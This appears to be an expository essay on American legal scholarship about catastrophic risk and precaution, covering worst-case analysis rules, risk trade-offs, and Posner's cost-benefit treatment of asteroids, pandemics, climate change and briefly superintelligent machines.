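# Legal scholarship on catastrophe and precaution, and its use by existential-risk researchers

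## How regulators treated unlikely disasters before 2000

Legal scholarship on catastrophic risk, most of it American and written since the 1990s, concerns how governments should deal with very unlikely disasters that could cause very large loss of life or social collapse, such as an asteroid impact or a runaway epidemic. Scholars differ on how large a disaster must be to count as catastrophic. Much of the field builds on the work of three people. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, studied the new dangers that safety measures create and the reasons governments neglect rare disasters. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge in Chicago and a founder of the economic analysis of law, published *Catastrophe* in 2004. Cass Sunstein, who taught law at Chicago and then at Harvard and ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, wrote on precaution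 and worst cases. Over the same period a separate group, at first mainly philosophers, began to study threats to the survival of humanity, and some of them later turned to the governance of artificial intelligence. They faced many of the same problems as the legal scholars. How much of the legal work did they use, how much did they work out again independently, and how much did they miss?

### What a small risk is worth

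American regulators already had a method for ordinary hazards, cost-benefit analysis, which compares the costs of a measure with its expected benefits, usually in money. It relies on expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. From 1981, an executive order by President Reagan required such an analysis for every major federal rule.

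Many rules exist to prevent deaths, so regulators need a dollar value for a death avoided, which they infer from what people pay or accept for small changes in risk. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death for an extra $600. Together they receive $6 million, and on average one of them dies as a result. That $6 million is called the value of a statistical life. The phrase is easily misunderstood, because the figure is the rate at which people trade money against small risks of death, not a price anyone accepted for a life. It is a poor guide to what people would want in return for a large risk.

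Suppose that a safety rule removes the same 1 in 10,000 risk for a million people. It prevents 100 expected deaths, worth $600 million, and passes the test if it costs less than that. Removing a one-in-a-million chance that 100 million people die also prevents 100 expected deaths, so the test values it at the same $600 million. But a regulator can estimate the first risk from accident records, while someone has to estimate the second without them because the event has never happened. A disaster that kills 100 million people at once may also be more than a million times as bad as 100 deaths.

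### Risk, uncertainty and precaution

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), proposed using "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. An insurer with decades of records on house fires faces risk. A government deciding whether to release an organism unlike any before it may be able to list the possible outcomes but have no basis for assigning odds to them. This is Knightian uncertainty. Some economists deny that it ever really arises, because anyone who has to choose acts as if some odds were true. Even if they are right, odds that an official had to invent carry no information about the organism.

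Daniel Farber, an environmental lawyer at Berkeley, explains in *Uncertainty* (2012) why large disasters often involve uncertainty in Knight's sense, where probabilities cannot be reliably estimated. In many systems, especially those whose effects feed back on their causes, extreme outcomes are much more likely than a bell curve would suggest, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. Because extreme events are rare, there is little or no data on them, and nobody can tell how quickly the tail thins out. Farber's example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which declined to discuss terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities in its environmental reviews because it could not quantify the risk. He thinks a policy of ignoring every harm that cannot be quantified is likely to lead to disaster.

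The precautionary principle addresses risks that regulators cannot reliably quantify. It is a family of rules of varying strength, with roots in West German environmental policy of the 1970s. Under the weak form, lack of proof of harm does not justify inaction, while the strong form bars an activity until someone has shown it to be safe.

Governments adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle in Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". It does not cover harms that are both small and reversible, and it does not require anyone to prove an activity safe before starting it.

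The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), the product of a three-day meeting in Racine, Wisconsin, is stronger. It calls for precaution whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, drops the requirement that measures be cost-effective, and places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. It does not specify how much proof is needed. The declaration of the first European "Seas at Risk" conference, held in Copenhagen in 1994, goes furthest. It holds that if the worst case for an activity is serious enough, even a small doubt about its safety is enough to stop it. Probability plays almost no part in this rule, which is close to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

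In *Beyond the precautionary principle* (2003), Sunstein objected that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all", not that it was too cautious. Stringent regulation and inaction both create risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids both. He quotes the Wingspread sentence about causes "not fully established" without the word "fully", which makes it look a little more sweeping than it is. Farber records the reply from the principle's defenders that people handle probabilities badly and a habit of precaution may correct the error. The weak form escapes Sunstein's objection because it only rules out one excuse for doing nothing. For the same reason it settles little, since a minister who accepts the Rio wording still has to decide how much to spend on a threat whose likelihood nobody knows.

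### The worst-case rule, 1978–1989

The United States never made the precautionary principle general law, but for some years its federal agencies worked under a rule similar in spirit. The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, requires agencies to write an environmental impact statement before any major federal action that significantly affects the environment. The Act also created the Council on Environmental Quality, a small body in the President's office. In November 1978, on an order from President Carter, the Council issued binding regulations, including one on missing information.

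The original rule, which the Council reprinted in the Federal Register (1986) when it amended the rule, required an agency to disclose gaps in its knowledge. If the missing information was essential to a reasoned choice and the cost of getting it was not exorbitant, the agency had to get it. If the cost was exorbitant, or nobody knew how to get it, the agency had to weigh the need for the action against the risk and severity of the possible harm. If the agency then went ahead, it had to add a "worst case analysis" to the statement and say how probable or improbable that case was.

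*Worst Case Analysis* (Masterman, 1989) recounts a modest example from the Council's 1981 guidance. If a cooling-water plant might suck in an unknown number of young fish, the agency in charge would have to consider the possible loss of the whole fishery.

In early 1983 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and neighbouring states, decided *Sierra Club v. Sigler*, the first appellate ruling on the regulation according to *CEQ's "Worst Case Analysis" Rule for EISs* (McChesney 1983). The Army Corps of Engineers was reviewing a proposed deepwater port at Galveston, and the court required it to analyse the loss of an oil tanker's entire cargo.

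The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, went further in two cases about herbicide spraying in Oregon's forests. In 1983 the Bureau of Land Management argued that it had to analyse a worst case only if the spraying would probably cause it. The court ruled that the agency had to describe the worst case first and consider its probability separately. A year later the court found the resulting analysis inadequate. Nobody had established a safe dose, so the agencies had to assume that the herbicides caused cancer, even though the Environmental Protection Agency had approved them, and then ask how likely that was. Masterman, a former acting deputy general counsel of that agency, opposes the rule and presents these rulings as evidence that it leads to absurd results. They can also be read as ordinary expected-value reasoning that states the size of the loss before its probability.

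In August 1983 the Council proposed to limit the rule to effects above an initial threshold of probability. Critics pointed out that this would exclude the rare and severe events for which the rule was most useful. *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis* (Yost 1983) defended the rule as a tool for "rare but important circumstances", in which an agency wants to do something that may have severe consequences and does not know what they will be. The Council withdrew the proposal in February 1984 and asked the public for advice instead.

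Most of the 161 responses cited problems with the requirement, while granting that agencies had to deal with uncertainty somehow. The most damaging objection was that the inquiry had no logical end, because anyone can make a worst case worse by adding another variable. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studied how people perceive risk, wrote that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis". The Seas at Risk formula has a similar problem, because a rule based on the worst possible outcome needs some way of deciding which outcomes count as possible, and that decision reintroduces probability.

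The Council removed the requirement in April 1986, after receiving 184 comments on its draft, 81 of them from business and industry and 30 from public interest groups. Under the new rule, an agency that could not get the information it needed had to state that it was missing, explain its relevance, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the impacts by methods "generally accepted in the scientific community". Agencies still had to evaluate unlikely but catastrophic impacts, provided that the analysis had credible scientific support, was not based on "pure conjecture", and stayed within the "rule of reason", the courts' standard for how much an impact statement must cover.

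The Council told commenters who feared weaker protection that its approach was less sensational and more professional, and that it gave reluctant agencies no way to avoid compliance. The 1978 rule had required, if crudely, both the probability and the size of a possible loss. After 1986, agencies no longer had to indicate probability, though the Council encouraged them to do so when they had reliable data. They also no longer had to weigh need against risk within the statement, since that now came at the end of the process. Their account of the size of the loss depended on accepted science, a reasonable standard for oil spills but an awkward one for a kind of disaster that nobody has yet studied.

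The Ninth Circuit kept requiring worst-case analyses even after the Council on Environmental Quality changed its rule, reasoning that the 1978 regulation had merely codified earlier case law. When the Forest Service proposed to permit a ski resort at Sandy Butte in Washington State, the appeals court wanted a worst-case analysis of the development's effect on the local mule deer. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). Justice Stevens wrote for a unanimous Court that the National Environmental Policy Act did not require worst-case analysis. Earlier cases had required agencies to describe environmental effects despite uncertainty, he explained, but had not prescribed that method. He also wrote that the Council had changed its rule for good reason, after considerable criticism, and that courts owed the new version substantial deference.

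Stevens allowed that the old worst-case regulation might well have been a permissible application of the Act, but he held that the Act does not dictate results. He wrote that it prohibits "uninformed" agency action, not unwise action, so the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if the entire deer herd would be lost. Even when it was in force, the worst-case rule had therefore required agencies only to put their analysis in writing.

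On 24 March 1989, five weeks before the decision, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef in Alaska and spilled over ten million gallons of crude oil. A law-journal note on the case, *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation*, opens with this irony. The spill was much the kind of accident that the Fifth Circuit had told the Corps to analyse at Galveston.

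The Council on Environmental Quality has since withdrawn all its regulations under the Act, including the 1986 replacement, as it confirmed in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). It did so because it concluded that it could not bind other agencies without Carter's order, which President Trump had revoked in January 2025. The Act still requires impact statements, and each agency now follows its own procedures for writing them.

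### Existential risk, and how to trace an argument

None of this gave officials a way to decide what to do about a disaster of enormous size and unknown probability, which is the problem Wiener, Posner and Sunstein worked on. Existential-risk researchers started from a more extreme case, the risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a catastrophe by almost any definition, but it would be existential only if humanity never recovered that potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term "existential risk" into academic use in 2002, before much of the legal work was written. AI governance, the research and policy work on steering the development and use of advanced AI, grew partly out of the same group of researchers.

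Comparing the two literatures requires a test that readers can check against the texts. A later work *engages* an earlier argument if it cites the argument and uses or disputes it. It *rederives* the argument if it reaches the same conclusion by the same reasoning without a citation. It *bypasses* the argument if it does neither where the argument was relevant. For example, Wiener argued that a precaution can create risks of its own. A paper on banning a technology engages his argument if it cites his analysis and applies it to the ban. It rederives the argument if it points out, without citing him, that the ban might push the work somewhere more dangerous. It bypasses the argument if it recommends the ban without considering whether the ban creates risks. The labels apply to single arguments, so one paper may engage one of Posner's arguments and bypass another.

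An author who does not cite Posner may still have read him years before and forgotten where the idea came from, or have learned of it from a colleague. "Rederived" therefore describes only the text, not how its author came to the idea.

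## Precautions that create risks of their own, 1995–2005

The American disputes over worst cases mostly concerned one danger at a time, such as an oil spill or a herbicide, and how much an agency had to know about it. Jonathan Wiener and the Harvard risk analyst John Graham edited *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), a volume of case studies in which they argued that measures against one danger often create or worsen another, and that governments are bad at noticing this. Whipple had made a similar observation ten years earlier in *Redistributing Risk*, describing bans that drove people to worse alternatives, though he granted that nobody knew how common such cases were. Graham and Wiener added a vocabulary and a classification for these effects, and an explanation of why officials keep overlooking them.

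### Four kinds of trade-off

Graham and Wiener use "target risk" for the danger that officials set out to reduce, and "countervailing risk" for any chance of harm that arises from the effort to reduce it. They sort countervailing risks into four types, according to whether the harm is of the same kind as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people.

| | Same kind of harm | Different kind of harm |
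|---|---|---|
| Same people | Risk offset: a ban on one sweetener moves consumers to another suspected carcinogen | Risk substitution: less chlorine in tap water means fewer cancers and more infections |
| Different people | Risk transfer: battery recycling moves lead exposure to people near smelters | Risk transformation: fuel-economy rules cut pollution and increase deaths in crashes |

American regulators banned cyclamates, a family of artificial sweeteners, on the grounds that they caused cancer. Consumers switched to saccharin. Tests then linked saccharin to cancer as well, so the ban produced an offset by Graham and Wiener's two questions. The offset was probably smaller than it looked in 1995, because the US government dropped saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens in 2000.

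Chlorine kills the microbes in drinking water but may cause cancer. Using less of it might prevent some cancers but would cause more infections. In the book's chapter on water, Susan Putnam and Wiener concluded that the extra infections would probably outweigh any benefit, according to *What's the Risk in Risk?* (1996), a review by Esty, a Yale environmental lawyer who had worked at the Environmental Protection Agency.

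Battery recycling shifts the same harm to different people, because recyclers have to smelt the old lead, which releases it into the air that workers and neighbours breathe.

Graham wrote the chapter on fuel economy. Carmakers responded to federal standards partly by making cars smaller, and people in smaller cars are more likely to die in a crash. The standards also saved less fuel than expected, because cheaper driving led people to drive more and more expensive new cars led them to keep their old ones longer. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington found that the highway safety agency had not properly considered whether a standard of 27.5 miles per gallon would cause more deaths.

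Rascoff and Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), classify the fuel-economy case as a transformation, but they note that the people who breathe exhaust fumes and the people who ride in cars are largely the same. An analyst who treated them as one group would call the case a substitution. The distinction matters mainly for fairness, because a measure that moves a risk from one group to another may wrong the people who now bear it even if the total number of deaths is unchanged.

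### Why officials overlook them

Graham and Wiener attribute these new risks mostly to institutions. Organised groups press agencies to reduce the risks that worry them, while the people who will bear the new risk often have no lobby and sometimes do not know about it. Congress also gives each agency a narrow task and rewards it for little else. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, restricted asbestos to prevent cancer, although asbestos was the ideal lining for car brakes and removing it might lead to more deaths on the highway. Mental shortcuts also play a part, as when the *Exxon Valdez* spill aroused far more passion than the steady damage from burning coal.

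Wiener, in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998), compared regulators with doctors, who call an injury "iatrogenic" when the treatment causes it. A Harvard team had reviewed more than 30,000 hospital records from New York State and found that medical care injured patients in 3.7 per cent of stays, and that 14 per cent of those injuries were fatal. The team attributed 72.3 per cent of the injuries to something other than a physician's error. Wiener concluded that the main cause was fragmentation, as when one specialist prescribes a drug without knowing of an allergy that another has recorded. He thought the same was true of government agencies, so blaming individual officials would achieve little.

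Graham and Wiener's proposed remedy was to "treat the whole patient". Esty found this too abstract to be useful and thought they had not followed their own diagnosis to its conclusion. He argued that if scattered authority causes the problem, the remedy is to centralize it. Graham and Wiener had endorsed only modest central oversight, while Esty preferred Stephen Breyer's proposal for a small group of White House experts with power over several agencies. By 1998 Wiener was calling for a "primary risk manager" for the whole regulatory state, like a family doctor who refers patients to specialists and keeps track of the results.

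### Risk-superior moves and optimal precaution

Wiener's clearest example of a trade-off was the airbag. According to federal figures, by early 1997 driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, or about 79 lives saved for each death. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, or only about five lives saved for each death.

A carmaker could fit weaker passenger airbags, which would kill fewer children and save fewer adults. Wiener pictures a curve showing every combination of protection against the two risks that is possible with existing means. Weakening the airbag moves society to another point on the same curve, and the choice between points is a matter of judgment. He and Graham use the term "risk-superior move" for a change that shifts the whole curve outward, so that both risks fall. In *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, Wiener (2020)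 describes the solution for airbags as putting children in the rear seat and building airbags that adjust to the person in front of them.

An older example comes from surgery. Joseph Lister reported in 1870 that deaths from infection after amputation at one hospital had fallen from 45 per cent to 15 per cent once surgeons used antiseptics. Patients no longer had to choose between a gangrenous leg and an even more dangerous operation. But antiseptics also damage living tissue, and Lister spent two decades looking for gentler ones before surgeons turned to sterilising their instruments with heat. Wiener concludes from this history that research on such improvements costs money and that each success eventually brings a new trade-off.

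When nobody has found a risk-superior move, an agency has to decide how much precaution to take. Wiener proposes that, to a first approximation, it should maximise ΔTR − ΔCR, where ΔTR is the reduction in the target risk and ΔCR is the increase in countervailing risks. Suppose that one safety rule would prevent 100 deaths and cause 40, while another would prevent 80 and cause five. A regulator who followed "do no harm" would reject both rules, one who ignored side effects would choose the first, and one who required only "more good than harm" would accept either. A regulator using Wiener's formula would choose the second, which saves a net 75 lives, compared with 60 for the first.

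At $6 million for each death avoided, preventing 80 deaths is worth $480 million, so the second rule appears to justify a cost of $470 million. Subtracting the five deaths that the rule causes lowers the benefit to $450 million, which is less than the cost. Even a countervailing risk much smaller than the target risk can therefore determine whether a rule is justified.

This is optimal precaution in the economist's sense, and it requires a great deal of information. Someone has to estimate the side effects, then the side effects of any remedy for them, and so on with no obvious end. Wiener recommends investigating until the cost of learning more exceeds the harm the knowledge would prevent. He admits that this advice is circular, because nobody can tell whether a side effect is worth examining without first examining it a little. He concludes that no exact solution exists and that such decisions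 are best left to institutions that can investigate at low cost.

Wiener also objects that agencies often assume the worst plausible figure for a target risk, for example by relying on the most sensitive species of test animal. They do this to err on the safe side, but it may raise the total risk if the resulting rule has side effects that they estimated less pessimistically or not at all. He prefers even-handed estimates of the target risk and the side effects.

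Wiener later made a stronger case for acting in advance against extreme global catastrophes, which leave nobody able to learn from a mistake. He also warned that a precaution against one catastrophe may bring on another.

### Side effects that do good

Most of the examples so far count against regulation. Rascoff and Revesz, both at New York University's law school, objected that regulation can also have good side effects, which they called ancillary benefits, and that an analyst who looks only for harms will reach consistently biased conclusions. When the United States tightened its limits on carbon monoxide from car exhausts to clean the air, fewer people died from accidental poisoning and suicide by exhaust fumes. Measures to cut greenhouse gases should also reduce ordinary air pollution.

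If the second rule in the worked example also prevented ten deaths from an unrelated cause, its net saving would rise from 75 lives to 85 and its benefit to $510 million, so it would pass the test again.

Graham and Wiener had mentioned such effects, which they called "coincident risk reductions", but expected them to be rarer than countervailing risks. They reasoned that interest groups push risks onto people who have no say, while no comparable force produces unplanned benefits. They also argued that an official who noticed that a rule would help people who had not lobbied for it would either seek their support in return or scale back the rule.

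Rascoff and Revesz answered that the first argument covers only risks that fall on other people, which are two of the four types, and that agencies usually hear from opposing lobbies. A lobby also has good reason to favour measures with ancillary benefits, since the beneficiaries become allies. Trimming those benefits is often impossible. For example, a limit on sulphur dioxide from power stations also lowers their greenhouse gas emissions, and an official could not remove the second effect and keep the first. Even where trimming is possible, it takes effort and gains the official nothing.

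Their argument is the stronger one, although neither side had counted how often good and bad side effects occur. In 2020, Wiener replied that the book had called for a full analysis of both harms and co-benefits. That is fair, but the book also gave readers a reason to expect little from looking for co-benefits.

The dispute had practical importance because in July 2001 the Senate confirmed Graham, by 61 votes to 37, as head of the White House office that reviews federal regulations. Rascoff and Revesz feared that the office would use risk trade-offs as one more way to block rules. In 2003, while Graham ran the office, the government issued Circular A-4, guidance on cost-benefit analysis that directed agencies to consider both the beneficial and the harmful side effects of rules.

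### The paralysis argument

Sunstein's objection that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance depends on countervailing risks. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) accepts that the principle applies only to risks that pass a minimal threshold of scientific plausibility, but a regulation may itself create a risk that passes this low threshold. He describes three ways this happens.

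A regulation can create risk by depriving people of something that would have protected them. Strict testing of new medicines keeps dangerous drugs off the market, but patients may die while they wait for good ones. A regulation can also lead people to substitutes with risks of their own. A country that gives up nuclear power will probably burn more coal.

Third, Sunstein argues that regulation can cause deaths by making people poorer, since poorer people tend to be less healthy. The estimates he cites range from one death for every $7 million of regulatory cost to one for every $50 million, with $15 million from one of the most careful studies. He applies them to a proposal to lower the limit on arsenic in American drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The stricter limit would cost more than $200 million a year and save anywhere from six lives to more than 100. At $7 million per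 death, the expense alone might kill almost 30 people a year. The rule could therefore save a hundred lives or cause more than twenty deaths on balance, depending on which estimates are right.

Wiener would not count those deaths as countervailing risks. He compares the income effect to a hospital's shortage of doctors rather than to a drug's side effects. The income effect restates a rule's cost in lives instead of dollars, so an analyst who had already entered the $200 million as a cost would count it twice by adding the deaths. Of Sunstein's three routes, only the income effect applies to every expensive regulation. Without it, the principle is paralysing only where regulation sacrifices a benefit or introduces a substitute danger, which Sunstein thinks is the usual case.

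In *Beyond the precautionary principle*, Sunstein draws mainly on psychology to explain why so many people think the strong principle gives guidance when, in his view, it gives none. He cites Wiener among those who had already stressed the range of risks at stake. People dislike losing something more than they like gaining the same thing (loss aversion), so they notice the harm a new technology may do and overlook the good they would forgo without it. They also judge dangers by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic), so plane crashes frighten them more than heat waves.

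People also neglect probability when an outcome is frightening enough. During the Washington-area sniper shootings of October 2002, many residents took precautions out of proportion to the danger, and Sunstein thinks some of these, such as extra driving, probably increased their risk. He adds that people tend to see nature as benign, and that they concentrate on one problem and miss its connections with others. Each of these habits leads people to overlook some risks, so the precautionary principle seems to point clearly towards controlling the ones they still notice.

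This explanation alone is not an argument against precaution. Defenders can reply that officials have their own biases, such as a preference for the short term, and that a rule favouring the environment corrects them. Sunstein accepts that the rule may do good in some settings. But there are often environmental reasons both for and against a technology, as with nuclear power, and the people who would benefit from a forbidden technology may be just as easy to ignore.

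### Are there really risks on every side?

Some defenders of precaution deny that the risks on each side are usually comparable. The Center for Progressive Reform, a group that favours strong environmental regulation, made this case in *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing*, written during the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. It wrote that critics of precaution talk as though every choice had equivalent risks on both sides, "and that's simply not true." If the alternative to offshore drilling is nuclear power, both options carry risks that must be weighed. If the alternative is to use less energy, drilling could cause a catastrophe, while using less energy carries no appreciable risk.

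Wiener had already noted that saving energy carries a risk, because better-sealed houses may trap polluted air. This is much less serious than a ruined fishery, however, and the comparison supports the Center. Risks on both sides defeat a rule that considers only whether risks exist, but people can still choose by comparing the sizes of the risks. Sunstein would agree, and the Center takes its statement of the principle from the Rio Declaration, the weak version that he calls unobjectionable.

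Noah Sachs, an environmental lawyer at the University of Richmond, defended the strong version in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011). On his account, it requires those who create a risk to study and justify it before imposing it on others, as American law already requires of companies that want to sell a new drug. It does not demand zero risk or rule out trade-offs. The principle avoids paralysis because the company has to prove its case and the regulator who keeps the drug off the market does not. Sunstein's objection about the patients who die waiting still applies. Whether the burden of proof is in the right place for drugs, or for some other technology, depends on how the harm from delay compares with the harm from a bad product, the comparison Graham and Wiener wanted agencies to make.

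Agencies can weigh risks on both sides and still reach a decision, as a dispute over smog showed. Ozone near the ground damages the lungs but also blocks some ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. Industry groups argued that a stricter ozone limit would therefore harm people, and the Environmental Protection Agency maintained that the Clean Air Act barred it from considering this. In 1999 the federal appeals court in Washington called it "bizarre" that a health statute should limit an agency to half of a substance's effects on health, and ordered the agency to consider ozone's benefits too. In 2001, after doing so, the agency proposed to keep the stricter limit because it judged the extra harm from ultraviolet light negligible compared with the benefit to people's lungs. Two economists who had criticised the agency's approach complained that it gave some of the evidence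 too little weight.

### Precaution in Europe and America

Many commentators at this time described Europe as precautionary and the United States as taking risks first and regulating later. The European Community's treaty, unlike any general American law, stated that environmental policy "shall be based on the precautionary principle". But the evidence for a difference in practice came mostly from a few famous disputes, such as the one over genetically modified food.

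James Hammitt, Wiener and several colleagues looked for a fairer sample. They listed almost 3,000 risks to health, safety and the environment, drew 100 at random, and judged whether Europe or the United States regulated each one more strictly in each year from 1970 to 2004. They published the results in 2005, and the comparison reappeared with a dozen case studies in *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), which Wiener edited with Michael Rogers, Hammitt and Peter Sand.

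European and American rules showed no significant difference in strictness when averaged over the 100 risks and the whole period. There was some sign of a modest shift towards stricter European rules after about 1990, but the most common pattern for a single risk was no change in which side was stricter. Both sides were selective in the case studies, with Europe more cautious about hormones in beef and genetically modified crops, and the United States more cautious about fine particles in the air and the spread of mad cow disease through donated blood.

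The scores measure how strictly each side regulated a target risk, not whether its rules reduced risk overall, so they don't establish which side protected its people better. They suggest that neither side applied precaution as a general principle. Sunstein's psychological account would predict this pattern, since it holds that each society guards against the dangers it happens to notice, but differences in lobbying, trade interests or recent scandals could also produce it.

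## Posner's Catastrophe and its arithmetic, 2004–2007

Wiener's formula for weighing a measure against its side effects requires estimates of the risks on both sides, but there may be no estimate for a disaster that has never happened. In *Catastrophe* (2004), Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to such disasters anyway and concluded that governments should spend more on preventing them. This was unexpected from a founder of the economic analysis of law, a school that had often argued against regulation. In a 2005 review, Wiener welcomed the book as evidence that cost-benefit analysis has no built-in bias against government action.

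### Four disasters

The first chapter of *Catastrophe* sorts catastrophes into natural ones, scientific accidents, other unintended man-made ones and intentional ones. Posner examines one risk from each group at length.

The natural catastrophe is an asteroid impact. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), a long review by a law professor at the University of Michigan, summarises the science. An asteroid ten kilometres across strikes the Earth about once every 50 to 100 million years and would kill most or all people through fire, tsunamis and several years of darkened skies. An asteroid one or two kilometres across strikes every 100,000 to a million years and could destroy an area the size of France.

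The scientific accident concerns the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, where physicists have been smashing gold nuclei together since 2000. The collisions release quarks, the constituents of protons and neutrons, and some physicists wondered whether a few of these might clump into a "strangelet", a particle of a kind of matter that nobody has ever observed. If a strangelet were stable and negatively charged, it would attract an ordinary nucleus, convert part of it and grow. It could then repeat this with other nuclei until the whole Earth was a ball about 100 metres across. Most experts consider this extremely unlikely.

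Posner's third risk is abrupt climate change. He thought the gradual warming that scientists then projected for 2100, between 1.4 and 5.8°C, was too small to justify the cost of stopping it. He worried instead about sudden shifts, such as the loss of an ice sheet that would raise the sea by five metres or more, or warming that released stored greenhouse gases and so caused further warming. The fourth risk is bioterrorism with an engineered germ that spreads through the air, is contagious long before symptoms appear, and resists every vaccine. *Anti-Prognostication* (Stone, 2005) recounts one of Posner's examples, in which Australian biologists accidentally made a lethal virus while working on a contraceptive vaccine for mice, then published their method.

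In a talk described in Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005), Posner confined the word "catastrophe" to events that threaten the whole world's population or very large parts of it. This excludes the influenza of 1918–1919, which killed 20 to 40 million people. He thought a natural pandemic unlikely to do much worse, because natural selection favours germs that do not kill their hosts too quickly, although he also wrote that nobody could rule out a deadlier flu. But not all four of his own cases fit his definition. He priced abrupt climate change as a permanent loss of 20 per cent of economic output, which Parson thought too small to qualify, since he would draw the line at the destruction of advanced civilisation.

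### Superintelligent machines

Posner also considered machines more intelligent than people. According to Stone, he compared them to genetically modified salmon that escape from a farm and displace the wild fish. He noted that chess is modelled on war and that IBM's computer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. He wrote that robots several generations later might defeat any nation in a war, and that someone might program one to enslave or destroy humanity.

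Posner then set the danger aside, mainly because it was far off. He thought the obstacle to a computer with the abilities of a human brain was software rather than hardware, and that such machines would become a real threat only after decades of scientific progress. He treated self-replicating nanomachines in much the same way, reasoning that there would be time to learn more about them and respond. Stone thought Posner had overestimated the difficulty of the software, and cited Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who expected computers capable of reasoning by 2030 or 2040.

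Posner therefore excluded the machines because of a forecast about timing. He did not argue that they would be harmless, and he did not quantify the danger. He reached a different conclusion about distant dangers in the book's last chapter, *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*. There he wrote that the total risk of disaster would be greater in several decades than in 2004, which gave governments time to prepare, "but we must begin". By that reasoning, a danger some decades away was a good subject for early study.

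### The price of extinction

To compare the harm from a disaster with the cost of preventing it, Posner had to put a dollar value on the deaths. The average estimate of the value of a statistical life was about $7 million. He thought this was too high for a global catastrophe, partly because it came from studies of rich countries and partly because the risk of extinction is smaller than any risk in those studies. He therefore used $50,000 per life for risks of death below one in a million.

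Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. He counted six billion people at $50,000 each, which comes to $300 trillion, and doubled this to allow for people not yet born.

Parson called the hundredfold cut Posner's "strangest proposal" and rejected all three reasons for it. Posner first argued that no study covers such small risks. Parson replied that none could easily do so, since at $5 million a life, removing a one-in-a-million risk is worth five dollars. The lack of studies is a gap in the evidence and does not support a lower value. Posner also argued that people ignore very small risks. They often do, but Parson pointed out that they tend to overestimate such risks when the danger is unfamiliar, dreaded or beyond their control.

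The third reason was an analogy with large risks. Suppose someone accepts a 1 in 1,000 risk of death for $7,000. Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers is about 167 times as dangerous, but few people would play it for 167 times the money, or $1.17 million. Because the price per unit of risk rises when the risk is very large, Posner supposed that it might fall when the risk is very small. Parson answered that the economic theory that predicts the rise also predicts a constant price for all risks below roughly 1 in 1,000.

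The cut also produces strange results. At $5 million a life, a person would pay five dollars to remove a risk of one in a million, but only about five cents to remove a slightly smaller one. The cut can put a lower dollar value on extinction than on a lesser disaster. Posner used $2 million a life for an asteroid strike that kills 1.5 billion people, because the risk was above his threshold. The total was $3 quadrillion, five times his figure for the death of everyone.

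Posner knew that economic theory did not support his figure of $50,000 a life. Wiener explains that Posner deliberately chose a low figure so that if a precaution was worth its cost even at that value, nobody could accuse him of inflating the benefits. This is a sound way to argue for a precaution that passes the test, but one that fails might still be worth its cost at a higher value of life. Wiener recalculated the loss at $7 million a life and got $42 quadrillion for the six billion people then alive, 70 times Posner's total, without counting any future people. Even a global average of about $1.5 million a life, which Wiener thought plausible, would give $9 quadrillion.

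Posner acknowledged that his allowance for future people was just as arbitrary. Discounting, which reduces the value of later benefits by a fixed percentage a year, gives distant generations almost no weight. At 5 per cent a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths 500 years from now. Without any discounting, future people outweigh the living almost completely. Posner cited an estimate by the physicist Adrian Kent that 100 quadrillion people might live on Earth before the Sun destroys it. At $50,000 each, they would be worth $5 sextillion, more than eight million times Posner's $600 trillion. He doubled the living population as a crude compromise between these extremes.

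### Inverse cost-benefit analysis

Posner's way round the missing probabilities comes from the law of accidents. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is negligent for failing to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Posner started from what governments already spend and worked back to the probability:

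P = E / L

Posner used a method he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. It divides E, the yearly spending on prevention, by L, the loss if the disaster happens. The result is P, the yearly probability at which the spending would equal the expected loss. If the real probability is clearly higher than P, the government is spending too little.

Both the spending and the probability have to be yearly figures. Posner (2006) illustrated this in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* with the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. If a wave like that comes once a century and kills 250,000 people, it kills an average of 2,500 a year, so planners should compare the yearly cost of sirens and public education with 2,500 deaths, not 250,000.

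| Disaster | Yearly spending | Loss | Implied yearly probability | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-kilometre asteroid | $4 million | $600 trillion | 1 in 150 million | 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100 million |
| Two-kilometre asteroid | $4 million | $3 quadrillion | 1 in 750 million | 1 in 250,000 |
| Engineered plague that kills 100 million Americans | $2 billion | $1 quadrillion | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 (Parson's guess) |
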